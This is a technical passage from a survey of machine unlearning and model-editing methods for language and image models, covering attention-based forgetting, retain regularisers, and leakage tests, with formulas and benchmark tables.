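A developer can use any of these methods for unlearning by making the new answer a refusal. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ordinary unlearning methods in two tests on Llama-2-7B. In the first, the model had to forget the answers to 40 questions about real authors and world facts, which it knew from pretraining. In the second, it had to forget the answers to 20 of 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts, which it had learned by fine-tuning. The scores below measure word overlap with the right answer. Before unlearning, they were 0.82 for the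 real facts and 1.00 for the contracts.

| Method | Real facts, forget | Real facts, keep | Contracts, forget | Contracts, keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
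| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

AlphaEdit had the best balance on the real facts. On the contracts, however, it wiped out most of what the model should have kept, and DPO and gradient difference did better. There are only two types of contract, so their vectors probably overlap more than those of unrelated world facts. WISE's results also depended on the model. On Mistral-7B, overlap on the real facts to be kept was only 0.13 after WISE and 0.66 after AlphaEdit.

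ROME and MEMIT ruined the model in both tests. Li and colleagues attribute this to the length of the series of edits. As a remedy, they join several forget questions into one and make a single edit for the group, which is possible because one refusal can answer many questions. They report that with this change, ROME and MEMIT outperformed all the ordinary unlearning methods on long series.

Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran a harder test, removing 20 of TOFU's invented authors with one edit for each of the 400 questions about them. They tried three kinds of new answer: the word "dummy", a wrong answer, and an evasive answer written by GPT-4. With "dummy", ROME's forget quality was 0.12, enough to pass TOFU's comparison with the retrained model, but the edited model's utility was only 0.153, compared with 0.614 for the retrained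 one. With the two longer kinds of answer, the edited model produced no output for many questions.

WISE kept utility at about 0.61 in this test, but its forget quality stayed below one in a million. This result is little evidence about the method, because the implementation did not apply the edits while the model was generating text. IKE, which puts examples of the new answers into the prompt, gave the best compromise. With wrong answers as the target, it had a forget quality of 0.249 and a utility of 0.473. But IKE changes no weights, so anyone who can use the model without those examples gets the original facts.

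In both comparisons, making hundreds of separate ROME edits, or even a few dozen, ruined the model. The evidence in favour of AlphaEdit comes from one group's test on 40 well-known facts, but the same group's test on contracts gave unfavourable results. The bank customer's records are more like the contracts than the well-known facts, because the bank's other customers have records in the same form.

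### Training attention away from the facts

Attention Shifting, which Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, introduced, trains the attention maps themselves. The developer first decides which tokens carry the facts. One way is to mask each token $t_i$ in turn and see how the model's uncertainty changes:

$$I(t_i)=\phi\big(P(y\mid x)\big)-\phi\big(P(y\mid x_{-i})\big)$$

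Here $\phi$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is higher when the prediction is less certain, and $x_{-i}$ is the text with the token masked. Tan and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of importance. But masking an important token should raise the entropy, which makes $I$ negative, so the printed formula seems to have the wrong sign. Their TOFU results do not depend on the formula, because for TOFU's tidy sentences they used a part-of-speech tagger and marked words such as nouns, names and verbs as important.

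The next step is to build a target for every attention map. If $a_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ originally paid to token $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 for important tokens and 0 for others, the target is

$$\hat a_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}(1-\lambda m_j)}{\sum_{j'}a_{ij'}(1-\lambda m_{j'})}$$

Suppose three tokens originally receive 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the attention, and only the first is important. With $\lambda=0.99$, the setting in the main experiments, their target shares are about 2, 71 and 27 per cent. In a sentence about someone's father, the attention taken from "hairdresser" goes to words such as "was" and "a".

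Training then reduces the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the current maps and their targets. This measure of the difference between two probability distributions is zero when they match:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb E_{x\in\mathcal D_f}\Big[\sum_{l,h}\mathrm{KL}\big(A_{l,h}(x)\,\Vert\,\hat A_{l,h}(x)\big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over all layers $l$ and heads $h$. In the example, the divergence starts at about 2.0 and can fall to zero, so minimizing it has a natural endpoint, unlike gradient ascent. A similar term for the retain set slightly increases attention to its important tokens. Because neither term contains a word probability, the method is closest to Forget-Me-Not, which also reduces attention to chosen tokens, but this method specifies where the lost attention should go.

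Training changes only small added modules. In the standard version, these adjust the queries and keys, which determine the attention maps. Tan and colleagues also tried placing them on the values, and accuracy on the forget set fell by 97.9 per cent, compared with 98.8 per cent for queries and keys. A layer's values do not affect its own attention map, so the loss can train them only through the maps of later layers. Training can therefore lower a loss on where the model attends by changing the information a layer passes on.

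When Tan and colleagues removed five of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-2-7B, overlap with the right answers fell to 0.16. In a stricter test of leakage, the removed tokens were absent from the model's five most probable next tokens 97 per cent of the time after Attention Shifting, but 47 per cent of the time after ULD, which subtracts the scores of an assistant model trained on the forget set. Accuracy on other invented authors rose from 0.70 to 0.76, and accuracy on general facts fell from 0.83 to 0.80. Rewording the questions or adding noise to them raised overlap with the right answers from 0.02 to at most 0.11.

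ULD matched the retrained model much more closely than Attention Shifting did, with a forget quality of 0.89 against 0.17. Tan and colleagues argue that a retrained model is the wrong standard when a refusal or silence is safer than a guess. Their model produced "Nobody knows" when asked where one author was born, whereas the ULD model changed her birthplace from Brussels to London.

Tan and colleagues report that the model never reproduced a removed fact and never hallucinated on the original questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The hallucination result is weaker than it sounds because GPT-4 counted a reply as a hallucination only if it was wrong but coherent, so garbled replies passed. In at least one published example, the model's reply to a question about an author's date of birth began "Jaime was born on" and then became garbled. They also used drastic settings, removing 99 per cent of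 the attention to important tokens and treating up to 60 per cent of the tokens in a text as important. When they removed only 80 per cent of that attention, the hallucination rate was 48 per cent.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well on a second benchmark, of web text that GPT-Neo models had memorised, than on TOFU. The web text contains code, web addresses and email text, in which the important tokens are harder to find. The method's own developers produced all these results. The customer's bank record, with its account numbers and abbreviations, may look more like the web text than like a TOFU biography.

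### A teacher with flattened attention

Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Un-learning*, use attention in a different way. They make a frozen copy of the model and divide its attention scores by an extra number, the temperature $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\tau\sqrt d}\right)V$$

With $\tau=1$ this is the original model. A higher temperature spreads attention more evenly. At $\tau=2.3$, the value for all the main TOFU runs, shares of 67, 24 and 9 per cent become about 49, 31 and 20. Nothing is trained at this stage, and no token needs a label. The copy then serves as a teacher on the forget set, and the model being trained, the student, learns to imitate its next-token probabilities:

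$$\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D_f}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $q$ is the teacher's distribution, $p_\theta$ the student's, and $T$ the number of tokens in the answer.

Despite its name, Attention Smoothing is therefore an output-level loss. The teacher's smoothed attention is used only to produce the target, as the original model's adjusted scores are in UNDIAL, and here too the gradient reaches zero when the model matches the target. The student keeps its normal temperature, and the loss does not require its attention to become flatter, so the student may match the teacher's predictions by changing its feed-forward weights instead. In the version for hazardous knowledge, Zare Zade and colleagues train only the feed-forward weights in layers 5 to 7, leaving all attention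 weights unchanged, and match the teacher's hidden states instead of its predictions.

For the method to work, flattening attention must harm facts more than grammar. Zare Zade and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the factual words in TOFU answers, then measured how the teacher's error grew with temperature. The error rose much more steeply for factual words than for words like "is" and "the". Smoothing only layers 6 to 8 had much the same effect as smoothing all of them. Zare Zade and colleagues also offer a theorem that some range of temperatures removes the facts and keeps the language fluent. The proof shows that facts disappear above one temperature and that fluency survives below another, but it assumes rather than proves that the first temperature is lower than the second. The measurements support that assumption.

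The table gives results, in per cent, for removing 20 TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B. Every method uses ordinary training on the retain set as its retain loss, except the refusal training in the fifth row, which uses a term that discourages refusals on retained questions.

| Method | Model utility | Forget efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.9 | 3.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 50.3 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 56.6 | 73.0 |
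| DPO | 0.0 | 74.3 |
| "I don't know" training with answer protection | 74.2 | 61.3 |
| Entropy maximisation | 73.4 | 46.0 |
| Attention Smoothing | 73.8 | 78.7 |

Attention Smoothing kept almost as much utility as the best alternative and removed more than any other method. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version with a different retain loss scored 71.8 and 77.0 on these two measures. Two other methods kept slightly more utility there, but neither had a forget efficacy above 66.

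Forget efficacy is the harmonic mean of five scores, which reward a model for not giving or favouring the right answer and for not repeating itself. Unlike TOFU's forget quality, it involves no comparison with a retrained model. Hossain and Kagal evaluated a retrained Llama-2-7B, which allows a rough comparison. On questions about the removed authors, that model had an overlap of 0.41 with the right answers and gave them an average probability of 0.15. The Attention Smoothing model had 0.35 and 0.13. If both groups calculated these scores in the same way, Attention Smoothing came close to the retrained model on both, though a formal test might still distinguish the two models.

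The student's replies are fluent but can be false. When prompted for an author born in Astana in 1952, it output "Yevgeny Grinch" instead of Nikolai Abilov. This is acceptable by the standard of a retrained model, but Tan and colleagues set out to prevent this kind of invention. Zare Zade and colleagues also combined smoothing with refusal training, which raised forget efficacy to 86.9 and utility to 75.6.

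They warn that too high a temperature produces gibberish. As $\tau$ grows, each head approaches a plain average of all the earlier values, and the teacher can no longer pick out the relevant words. The teacher almost always wrote nonsense above 4, so they searched lower temperatures and usually found a workable range between 2 and 3. The results changed little between 2.0 and 2.8, but at 3.0, forget efficacy in the test with ten authors dropped from 81.6 to 75.0. A developer should read some of the teacher's output before training, since the student will learn its faults.

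Zare Zade and colleagues ran all the tests, which go well beyond TOFU. On the MUSE benchmark's Harry Potter books, the version with the better balance reduced the knowledge score to 28.6, close to the retrained model's 30.3. But the privacy score changed only slightly, from −57.3 to −51.0 per cent, so a membership attack could still detect that the model had trained on the books. When they made Llama-3-8B forget real people, its accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 75.5 to between 63.9 and 68.8 per cent, depending on the retain loss. On hazardous knowledge, the method did about as well as RMU.

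### Suppressing attention values

Both methods above flatten or redirect attention weights, at least in the target. In *SIEVE*, Goh, Cap and colleagues (2026) instead suppress the values in models that answer questions about pictures. They argue that redirecting attention leaves the content in place, so an attacker who can supply the right attention map may recover it. If the values are zero, a head passes on nothing wherever it attends.

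Their task is unusually selective. Given a photograph of an invented person, the model must forget that person's profession, for instance, but still name a hobby. The forget loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}=-\lambda_F\,\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_E\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{l\in\mathcal H}\lVert V^{(l)}\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training error on the forget examples, $V^{(l)}$ contains the values at layer $l$, and $\mathcal H$ is the set of layers involved. The first term is gradient ascent and the second pushes the values towards zero. On the retain set, SIEVE trains normally and keeps the values close to those of a frozen copy.

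Goh and colleagues removed each part in turn to see what it contributed. The figures show the percentage of questions about pictures that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly. The last column comes from a test split that varies the pictures, where lower is again better.

| Version | Forget | Keep | Forget, varied pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.7 | 43.8 | 50.2 |
| SIEVE | 20.1 | 39.2 | 44.4 |
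| Without value suppression | 57.4 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| Without gradient ascent | 64.4 | 39.1 | 46.2 |
| Without keeping retained values close | 15.3 | 18.5 | 14.1 |

Suppressing values without gradient ascent removed very little, so the case for intervening on values depends on combining the two. The combination worked well on the training pictures but lost most of its effect when the pictures varied. This did not happen with a second model, Qwen2-VL, where accuracy fell from 52.8 to 27.7 per cent on the forget set and from 45.6 to 28.0 per cent on the varied pictures. On text-only questions, however, the same model's accuracy on the test split rose from 25.1 to 34.9 per cent. SIEVE dates from October 2026, and its developers tested it on one benchmark, which they adapted to their own task. That is too little evidence to show whether value suppression would work in a text-only model.

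### What later attention heads still carry

An edited or unlearned model can pass the usual tests and still produce the old answer in another context. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, traced part of this problem to attention heads in the later layers. In their example, an edited Llama-3-8B correctly completed a sentence with the new American president's name. When they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the sentence, the model completed it with Biden's name instead.

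They repeated this with three kinds of opening: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, a repetition of it, and a question containing it. After AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer to every prompt used for the editing, but returned to the old answer in 72.5 per cent of cases after the Wikipedia summary and 34.5 per cent after the question. These rates don't show how often the problem would arise in ordinary use, because Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which ROME or one of two other editing methods had already failed.

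To find the cause of the reversal, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the vectors inside the model into word probabilities at each layer. Feed-forward parts tended to lower the old answer's probability, while certain attention parts in later layers raised it. The researchers then switched off the attention heads whose own output gave the old answer a probability above 10 per cent. In Llama-3-8B after ROME, the old answer's final probability fell from 57.2 to 35.6 per cent and the new answer's rose from 16.5 to 20.7 per cent. The heads therefore helped cause the reversal, but the old answer was still more likely than the new one, so they were not the only cause.

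Copying could explain some of this more simply than stored knowledge. All three openings contain the old answer, and attention heads can copy words from earlier in the text, so a head that brings "Biden" to the end of the sentence may be copying it from the question in front. Putting an unrelated politician's name in the opening would help to separate the two explanations. If the model repeated that name just as often, copying would be enough to explain the result. Other evidence suggests that the knowledge does survive. Hossain and Kagal cite 2023 work by Vaidehi Patil and colleagues, who used the model's hidden states and reworded questions to recover facts that ROME and MEMIT had deleted.

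Xie and colleagues also examined a Llama-3.2-3B model that could still produce the answers unlearning was meant to remove. Some attention heads in later layers were still active in this model. Each head's output is a weighted sum of fixed directions, and removing the 10 per cent of those directions that contributed most to the old answer reduced its probability from 54.0 to 29.0 per cent. This links the heads to failed unlearning, but only in one small model and in cases chosen because unlearning had failed.

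These findings matter for the attention methods too. ROME changes a feed-forward matrix and leaves every later attention head unchanged. Attention Shifting trains the attention maps in all layers, but it suppresses attention to facts only on the texts in its forget set. Attention Smoothing may leave the heads unchanged if the student can match its teacher in some other way. Neither Tan and colleagues' exclusion test nor forget efficacy measures what happens inside the model. A developer with the weights could apply the logit lens to the later heads after either method, using reworded prompts that do not contain the removed answer.

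## Protecting what the model should keep

A regulariser limits the damage that unlearning does to other text and pictures by holding something fixed, such as the model's outputs on chosen examples, most of its weights, or its response along certain directions.

### Holding outputs in place

The simplest retain loss for a language model is cross-entropy, the ordinary training error, computed on the retain set:

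$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D_r}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The main alternative compares the new model's predictions with those of the original model, $p_0$. Maini and colleagues used this form for TOFU:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb E_{x\in\mathcal D_r}\Big[\frac1{|x|}\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

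Cross-entropy trains the model on the right answers again and can improve it. The KL term starts at zero and grows as the new model's predictions drift from the original's, so it preserves the original's mistakes along with its knowledge. Some researchers reverse the two distributions in the KL term, as in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024). *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) keeps the order above because that order penalises the new model for giving a low probability to tokens that the original was confident about.

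Tan and colleagues compared the two retain losses while removing five of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-2-7B. They used gradient ascent, NPO and an inverted hinge loss, which lowers the right token's probability and raises that of an alternative. The first two columns of the table give word overlap with the right answers. Before unlearning, overlap on the neighbouring authors was 0.68 and accuracy on general facts was 0.83.

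| Method | Removed authors | Neighbouring authors | General facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| with KL | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| with cross-entropy | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| with KL | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| with cross-entropy | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Inverted hinge loss | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| with KL | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| with cross-entropy | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

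With gradient ascent, cross-entropy preserved almost all the neighbouring knowledge and KL preserved very little. The gap was also large when removing one author (0.62 for cross-entropy against 0.36 for KL) or ten (0.59 against 0.19). With NPO, however, KL did better than cross-entropy for five authors and about as well for one and ten. KL's failure therefore seems to depend on gradient ascent rather than on a general weakness as a regulariser.

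Tan and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the order of the two distributions could. Suppose the original model gave the right token in a retained sentence a probability of 0.95, and unlearning has reduced it to 0.001, with one wrong token taking the rest. Cross-entropy now pulls the right token's score up with a gradient of size 0.999, and KL in Maini and colleagues' order with one of 0.949. In the reversed order, the gradient on a token's score is

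$$p_v\Big(\log\frac{p_v}{p_{0,v}}-\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\Vert p_0)\Big)$$

where $p_v$ and $p_{0,v}$ are its new and original probabilities. For the right token this has a size of only 0.01. A reversed KL term can resist gradual drift, but it can hardly repair a prediction that has already collapsed. Gradient ascent causes that kind of collapse quickly, whereas NPO's fading gradient makes it less likely. Tan and colleagues print no formula for their KL term, so this remains a guess, which a run with each order would test.

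Results from other studies are mixed. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) reports that KL often does better in experiments. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give scores for retained knowledge on the Harry Potter part of MUSE, which fell from 66.9 to 37.2 after gradient ascent with KL and to 44.6 after NPO with KL. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) replaces KL with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average. Its smaller gradients make training steadier but weaken the pull back towards the original model. When Ling and colleagues used that paper's method to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 58.1 to 24.0 per cent, about chance level.

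*SEPS* (2025) describes answer preservation, a retain loss meant to stop refusals from spreading to other questions. On retained questions, it keeps the original answer probable and makes the refusal less probable.

### Limiting changes to the weights

With a small LoRA adapter (rank 8) on a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, training adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adapter restricts the form of the change but not its size. Tan and colleagues used adapters for every row in the table above, and gradient ascent still erased most of the neighbouring knowledge.

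A penalty on the weights does limit the size. UCE's third term treats all weights alike, but some matter much more than others. Selective Amnesia, which Alvin Heng and Harold Soh introduced for image models in 2023, borrows a more selective penalty from research on learning new tasks without forgetting old ones:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{o})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^o$ is the original value of weight $i$, and $F_i$ is its Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the model's log-likelihood with respect to that weight. Moving a weight with an $F_i$ of 100 adds the same penalty as moving a weight ten times as far when its $F_i$ is 1. Near the end of ordinary training, $F_i$ approximates the curvature of the error (the diagonal of the Hessian matrix), so the penalty estimates how much the error will rise. The estimate is unreliable for large changes and ignores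 interactions between weights.

A mask goes further and freezes the unselected weights completely. SalUn chooses its mask once, before training. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, found that the number of weights such a test selects changes after every update. Their method, TRuST, therefore computes a new mask at each step. It generates a picture of the target, computes the picture's CLIP score, and selects the cross-attention weights that affect this score most:

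$$m_i=\mathbb 1\big(|\partial\,\mathrm{CLIP}/\partial\theta_i|>\mu+2\sigma\big)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gradients' sizes. One version of the loss penalises the number of selected weights, and another penalises how strongly the predicted noise depends on them. Both add ordinary training on pictures to keep.

Mansi and colleagues compared these methods on removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last column gives the success rate of adversarial prompts that an attacker optimised against the edited model.

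| Method | Change in FID | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Amnesia | 7.62 | 26.8 |
| SalUn | 27.31 | 32.0 |
| TRuST, number of weights | 0.016 | 1.2 |
| TRuST, dependence on weights | 0.030 | 1.8 |

TRuST's lead is very large, but its source is uncertain. The penalty printed in the first version is a plain count, which has no useful gradient, and the formula doesn't show how training could reduce it. Recomputing SalUn's mask at every step also reduced the damage to nearby concepts, though by less than TRuST did.

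The mask alone did not protect the model. Without the pictures to keep, removing "dog" also damaged pictures of cats, though not those of mountains and rocks. Setting the 23 weights selected for Van Gogh to zero removed his style but spoiled unrelated pictures, such as a realistic one of a man. Setting the 14 weights selected for "dog" to zero did not stop the model from drawing dogs.

### Limiting the direction of the change

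A null-space constraint allows only changes $\Delta W$ for which $\Delta W\,r=0$ for every listed input $r$, so the outputs for those inputs stay the same. AlphaEdit uses such a constraint for facts in language models. In the earlier two-dimensional example, UCE moved the zebra at $(0.8, 0.6)$ although it was on the preserved list. A null-space edit responds only to the part of an input that lies along $(0.6,-0.8)$, at right angles to the zebra. It can move the horse to $(0,1)$ without moving the zebra, but an unlisted cow then moves from $(0,1)$ to $(1.33,-0.33)$, even further than under UCE. The guarantee covers the listed inputs and what can be built from them by adding and scaling, but the edit may do more damage to other inputs.

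CARE, the method that Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, propose for image models, replaces the strict constraint with an adjustable one. It edits the cross-attention values during generation and leaves the weights alone, so anyone running the model can omit it. An earlier method, AdaVD, subtracts the part of each value $v$ that lies along the target's value $t$. CARE subtracts along a different direction, $d$:

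$$d=\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}b_mb_m^{\top}+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t,\qquad v'=v-\delta\,\frac{d\cdot v}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

The $b_m$ are the values of $M$ anchors, which are concepts to keep, and $\delta$ is a gate that stays near zero unless $v$ resembles the target. A small $\gamma$ turns $d$ away from whatever the anchors share with the target, and a very large one makes CARE the same as AdaVD. For a target at $(1,0)$ and one anchor at $(0.8,0.6)$, with $\delta=1$, AdaVD removes the target completely and moves the anchor by 0.8. With $\gamma=0.2$, CARE moves the anchor by only 0.22 but leaves 65 per cent of the target's length.

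In practice the trade-off was often better than that. When Upman and colleagues removed Bruce Lee from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the CLIP score for his prompts was 18.4 with CARE and 20.7 with AdaVD, and the FID for Tom Cruise was 5.9 with CARE and 13.1 with AdaVD (lower is better for both). CARE was less successful at removing Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, where Mickey's CLIP score was 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD.

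In training, the developer can constrain the gradients instead. If $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the ordinary training error on the forget and retain sets, gradient surgery removes their shared part before an ascent step:

$$\bar g_f=g_f-\frac{g_r\cdot g_f}{g_r\cdot g_r}\,g_r$$

A sufficiently small step along $\bar g_f$ leaves the retain error almost unchanged. Larger steps can still ruin the model, as Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, report. Their own method has no ascent step. It trains on the retain set and adds a penalty that pushes the two gradients towards a right angle:

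$$\mathcal L_{\text{UNO}}=\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}+\beta\left(\frac{g_r\cdot g_f}{\lVert g_r\rVert\,\lVert g_f\rVert}\right)^2$$

One test of UNO removed the digit 1 from a small model of handwritten digits with an original FID of 20.7. Gradient ascent raised the FID to 612.3, and alternating it with ordinary steps on the retain set still gave 266.9. UNO gave 21.8. It also worked on a diffusion transformer with 675 million weights, where it replaced golden retrievers with labradors. A strong setting of ESD did the same in about a third of the time, with a slightly worse FID. The right angle between gradients is also a local property, since it concerns only the sampled examples at the current weights.

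### Choosing the retain set

*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* warns that retain data can't cover everything a model knows, so a retain loss doesn't rule out collapse. Tan and colleagues found that adding more neighbouring authors or general facts to the retain set mainly protected knowledge of the kind they added. With only 40 retained examples, all the older methods they tested made the model lose a lot of both kinds.

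In one test, however, concepts left out of the retain set fared no worse than those in it. Mansi and colleagues split 80 everyday concepts into two halves and used one half as the retain set. The CLIP score fell from 0.310 to 0.305 on that half and from 0.309 to 0.307 on the other. But an average over everyday concepts is weak evidence about the concepts closest to the target, which is where the damage to cats occurred.

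The retain set should therefore include plenty of material close to the target. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of neighbour. If the target is the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi, direct neighbours are people and things connected to him, while Petrarch is an indirect neighbour who shares only his context. Texts with similar sentence structure are also neighbours, and the paper cites work that found unlearning harms performance on these most. *Opt-Out* (2024) finds direct neighbours automatically by choosing ten people whose Wikipedia pages and the target's link to each other. For the bank customer, the most useful examples are probably other customers' records in the same format, with some ordinary text to protect general ability.

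Material too close to the target can restore it. When Tan and colleagues tested a series of removal requests, retain data that resembled the removed text could partly reverse earlier removals. A KL term computed on a document that mentions the customer's income would train the model to keep predicting that income, so the developer should search the retain set for the target first. Upman and colleagues found a similar problem with CARE's anchors. When the target was Bruce Lee, closely related anchors left his CLIP score at 22.9, compared with 17.2 for more distant ones, and also protected Tom Cruise less well.

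### Setting the weight

The best value of $\lambda$ differs between methods because their losses have different units. RA², a method by Ling and colleagues, resembles RMU, but it pulls the hidden states of hazardous text towards nearby states from ordinary text instead of in a random direction. Ling and colleagues varied the weight of its retain loss on Zephyr-7B. The last column gives MMLU accuracy when a hazardous question and its options came before the harmless question.

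| Retain weight | Hazardous biology (%) | MMLU (%) | MMLU after a hazardous question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| 0 | 24.0 | 26.8 | 26.9 |
| 80 | 27.3 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
| 260 | 29.3 | 56.6 | 43.0 |

A developer who checked only ordinary MMLU questions might stop at 80, where the model is still close to guessing if hazardous material comes first. The RMU model had the same weakness. It scored 56.5 per cent on ordinary questions but 29.5 per cent when they followed a hazardous one. In one example, it correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but after a preface about biosecurity it produced "This is a saaaa".

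Too much protection leaves the target in place. In Tan and colleagues' table, adding cross-entropy to the inverted hinge loss raised overlap on the removed authors from 0.25 to 0.52. In CARE, a smaller $\gamma$ means more protection. At $\gamma = 0.05$, the FID for Tom Cruise, whom the model was supposed to keep, was an excellent 4.1. But the CLIP score for Bruce Lee, the target, was 30.0, almost the same as the unedited model's 30.8. A developer who looked only at retention would have chosen this setting, although it removed almost nothing.

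A sensible procedure is to fix the pass mark for removal first, try widely spaced values of $\lambda$, and discard those that fail. From the rest, the developer can choose the value that does best on close neighbours left out of the retain set, including harmless questions that mention the target's subject. The weight can also vary during training. Tan and colleagues found that the forget and retain gradients of Attention Shifting conflicted at first, with a cosine of about −0.3, but much less later. Adjusting the weight during training gave an overlap of 0.74 on neighbouring authors, compared with 0.66 for the best fixed weight.

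### Searching for the most sensitive concepts

A developer may not know which concepts an edit will damage. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (Bui, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) measured this damage in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Removing "garbage truck" damaged the model's ability to generate boats, cars and buses, but hardly affected its output for neutral prompts such as "a photo" or an empty prompt. Many earlier methods preserved those neutral prompts, which needed little protection.

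Their method looks for the most affected concept before each training step and preserves that one:

$$\min_\theta\max_{c_a\in\mathcal R}\ \lVert\epsilon_\theta(c_e)-\epsilon^{*}(c_n)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\epsilon_\theta(c_a)-\epsilon^{*}(c_a)\rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon^{*}$ is the frozen original model's prediction, $c_e$ is the concept to erase, $c_n$ is a neutral prompt, and $\mathcal R$ is the list of candidates. The search is limited to real words because an unrestricted search over embeddings soon drifted to plain backgrounds in the object's colour.

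Bui and colleagues removed five of ten object classes at once and measured how often a classifier still recognised the other five. The rate was 78.0 per cent for the original model, 55.2 with their method, 44.2 with Concept Ablation, 41.2 with ESD and 23.4 with UCE. With each of the four methods, the classifier failed to recognise at least 95 per cent of the removed objects. The search helped, but recognition of the kept classes still fell by more than 20 points, and concepts that overlap with the target may limit what any regulariser can preserve. The candidate list also needs care, because "naked" was among the words most affected by removing "nudity", and preserving it would work against the removal.

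The table below lists methods that suit each regulariser. Zare Zade and colleagues list both cross-entropy and KL as standard regularisers for gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and refusal training, but Tan and colleagues' results favour cross-entropy for gradient ascent.

| Regulariser | Methods it fits | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the retain set | Gradient ascent, NPO | Collapse and loss of neighbouring facts |
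| KL to the original model | NPO, DPO | Gradual drift in predictions |
| Answer preservation | "I don't know" training | Refusals that spread to other questions |
| Matching hidden states | RMU, RA² | Gibberish on ordinary text |
| Adapter | Any trained loss | Changes spread across all the weights |
| Fisher penalty | Training on predicted noise | Large changes to sensitive weights |
| Saliency mask | SalUn, TRuST | Changes to weights unrelated to the target |
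| Null-space constraint | AlphaEdit and other closed-form edits | Altered outputs for listed facts or concepts |
| Covariance-aware direction | CARE and other edits of attention values | Damage to concepts that share features with the target |
| Orthogonal gradients | Training with both a forget and a retain set | Forget and retain updates that conflict |
| Adversarial preservation | Concept Ablation, ESD | Damage to related concepts that the developer did not list |

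## Checking image models for leakage and damage to related concepts

Neither a regulariser nor a list of preserved concepts guarantees what the finished model will draw, so the developer has to check whether the target still appears under prompts that don't name it and whether the edit also removed similar concepts. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, September 2026), the source of the earlier jockey example, measured both problems in the same edited models.

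### Thirteen methods and four kinds of prompt

The researchers applied thirteen methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove the concept of a dog, bear, horse, cat or castle. Each edited model generated pictures from four sets of prompts. Direct prompts name the target. Indirect prompts avoid the name but use words that often occur with it in the captions of LAION, a huge collection of web pictures, such as "saddle" and "polo" for a horse or "moat" and "drawbridge" for a castle. Neighbour prompts name similar concepts, such as a donkey, and control prompts name unrelated ones, such as a cactus or a melon.

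A CLIP-based classifier gave each picture the best-fitting of 65 labels. Erasure is the percentage of pictures from direct prompts that get any label other than the target's. Leakage is the percentage of pictures from indirect prompts that get the target's label. For each neighbour, Wang and colleagues divide the edited model's recognition rate by the original model's, then average over the neighbours. A neighbour recognised in 80 per cent of the original model's pictures and 60 per cent of the edited model's scores 75. They score the unrelated concepts the same way. The table gives averages over the five targets.

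| Method | How it works | Erasure | Neighbours kept | Unrelated kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Closed-form edit | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
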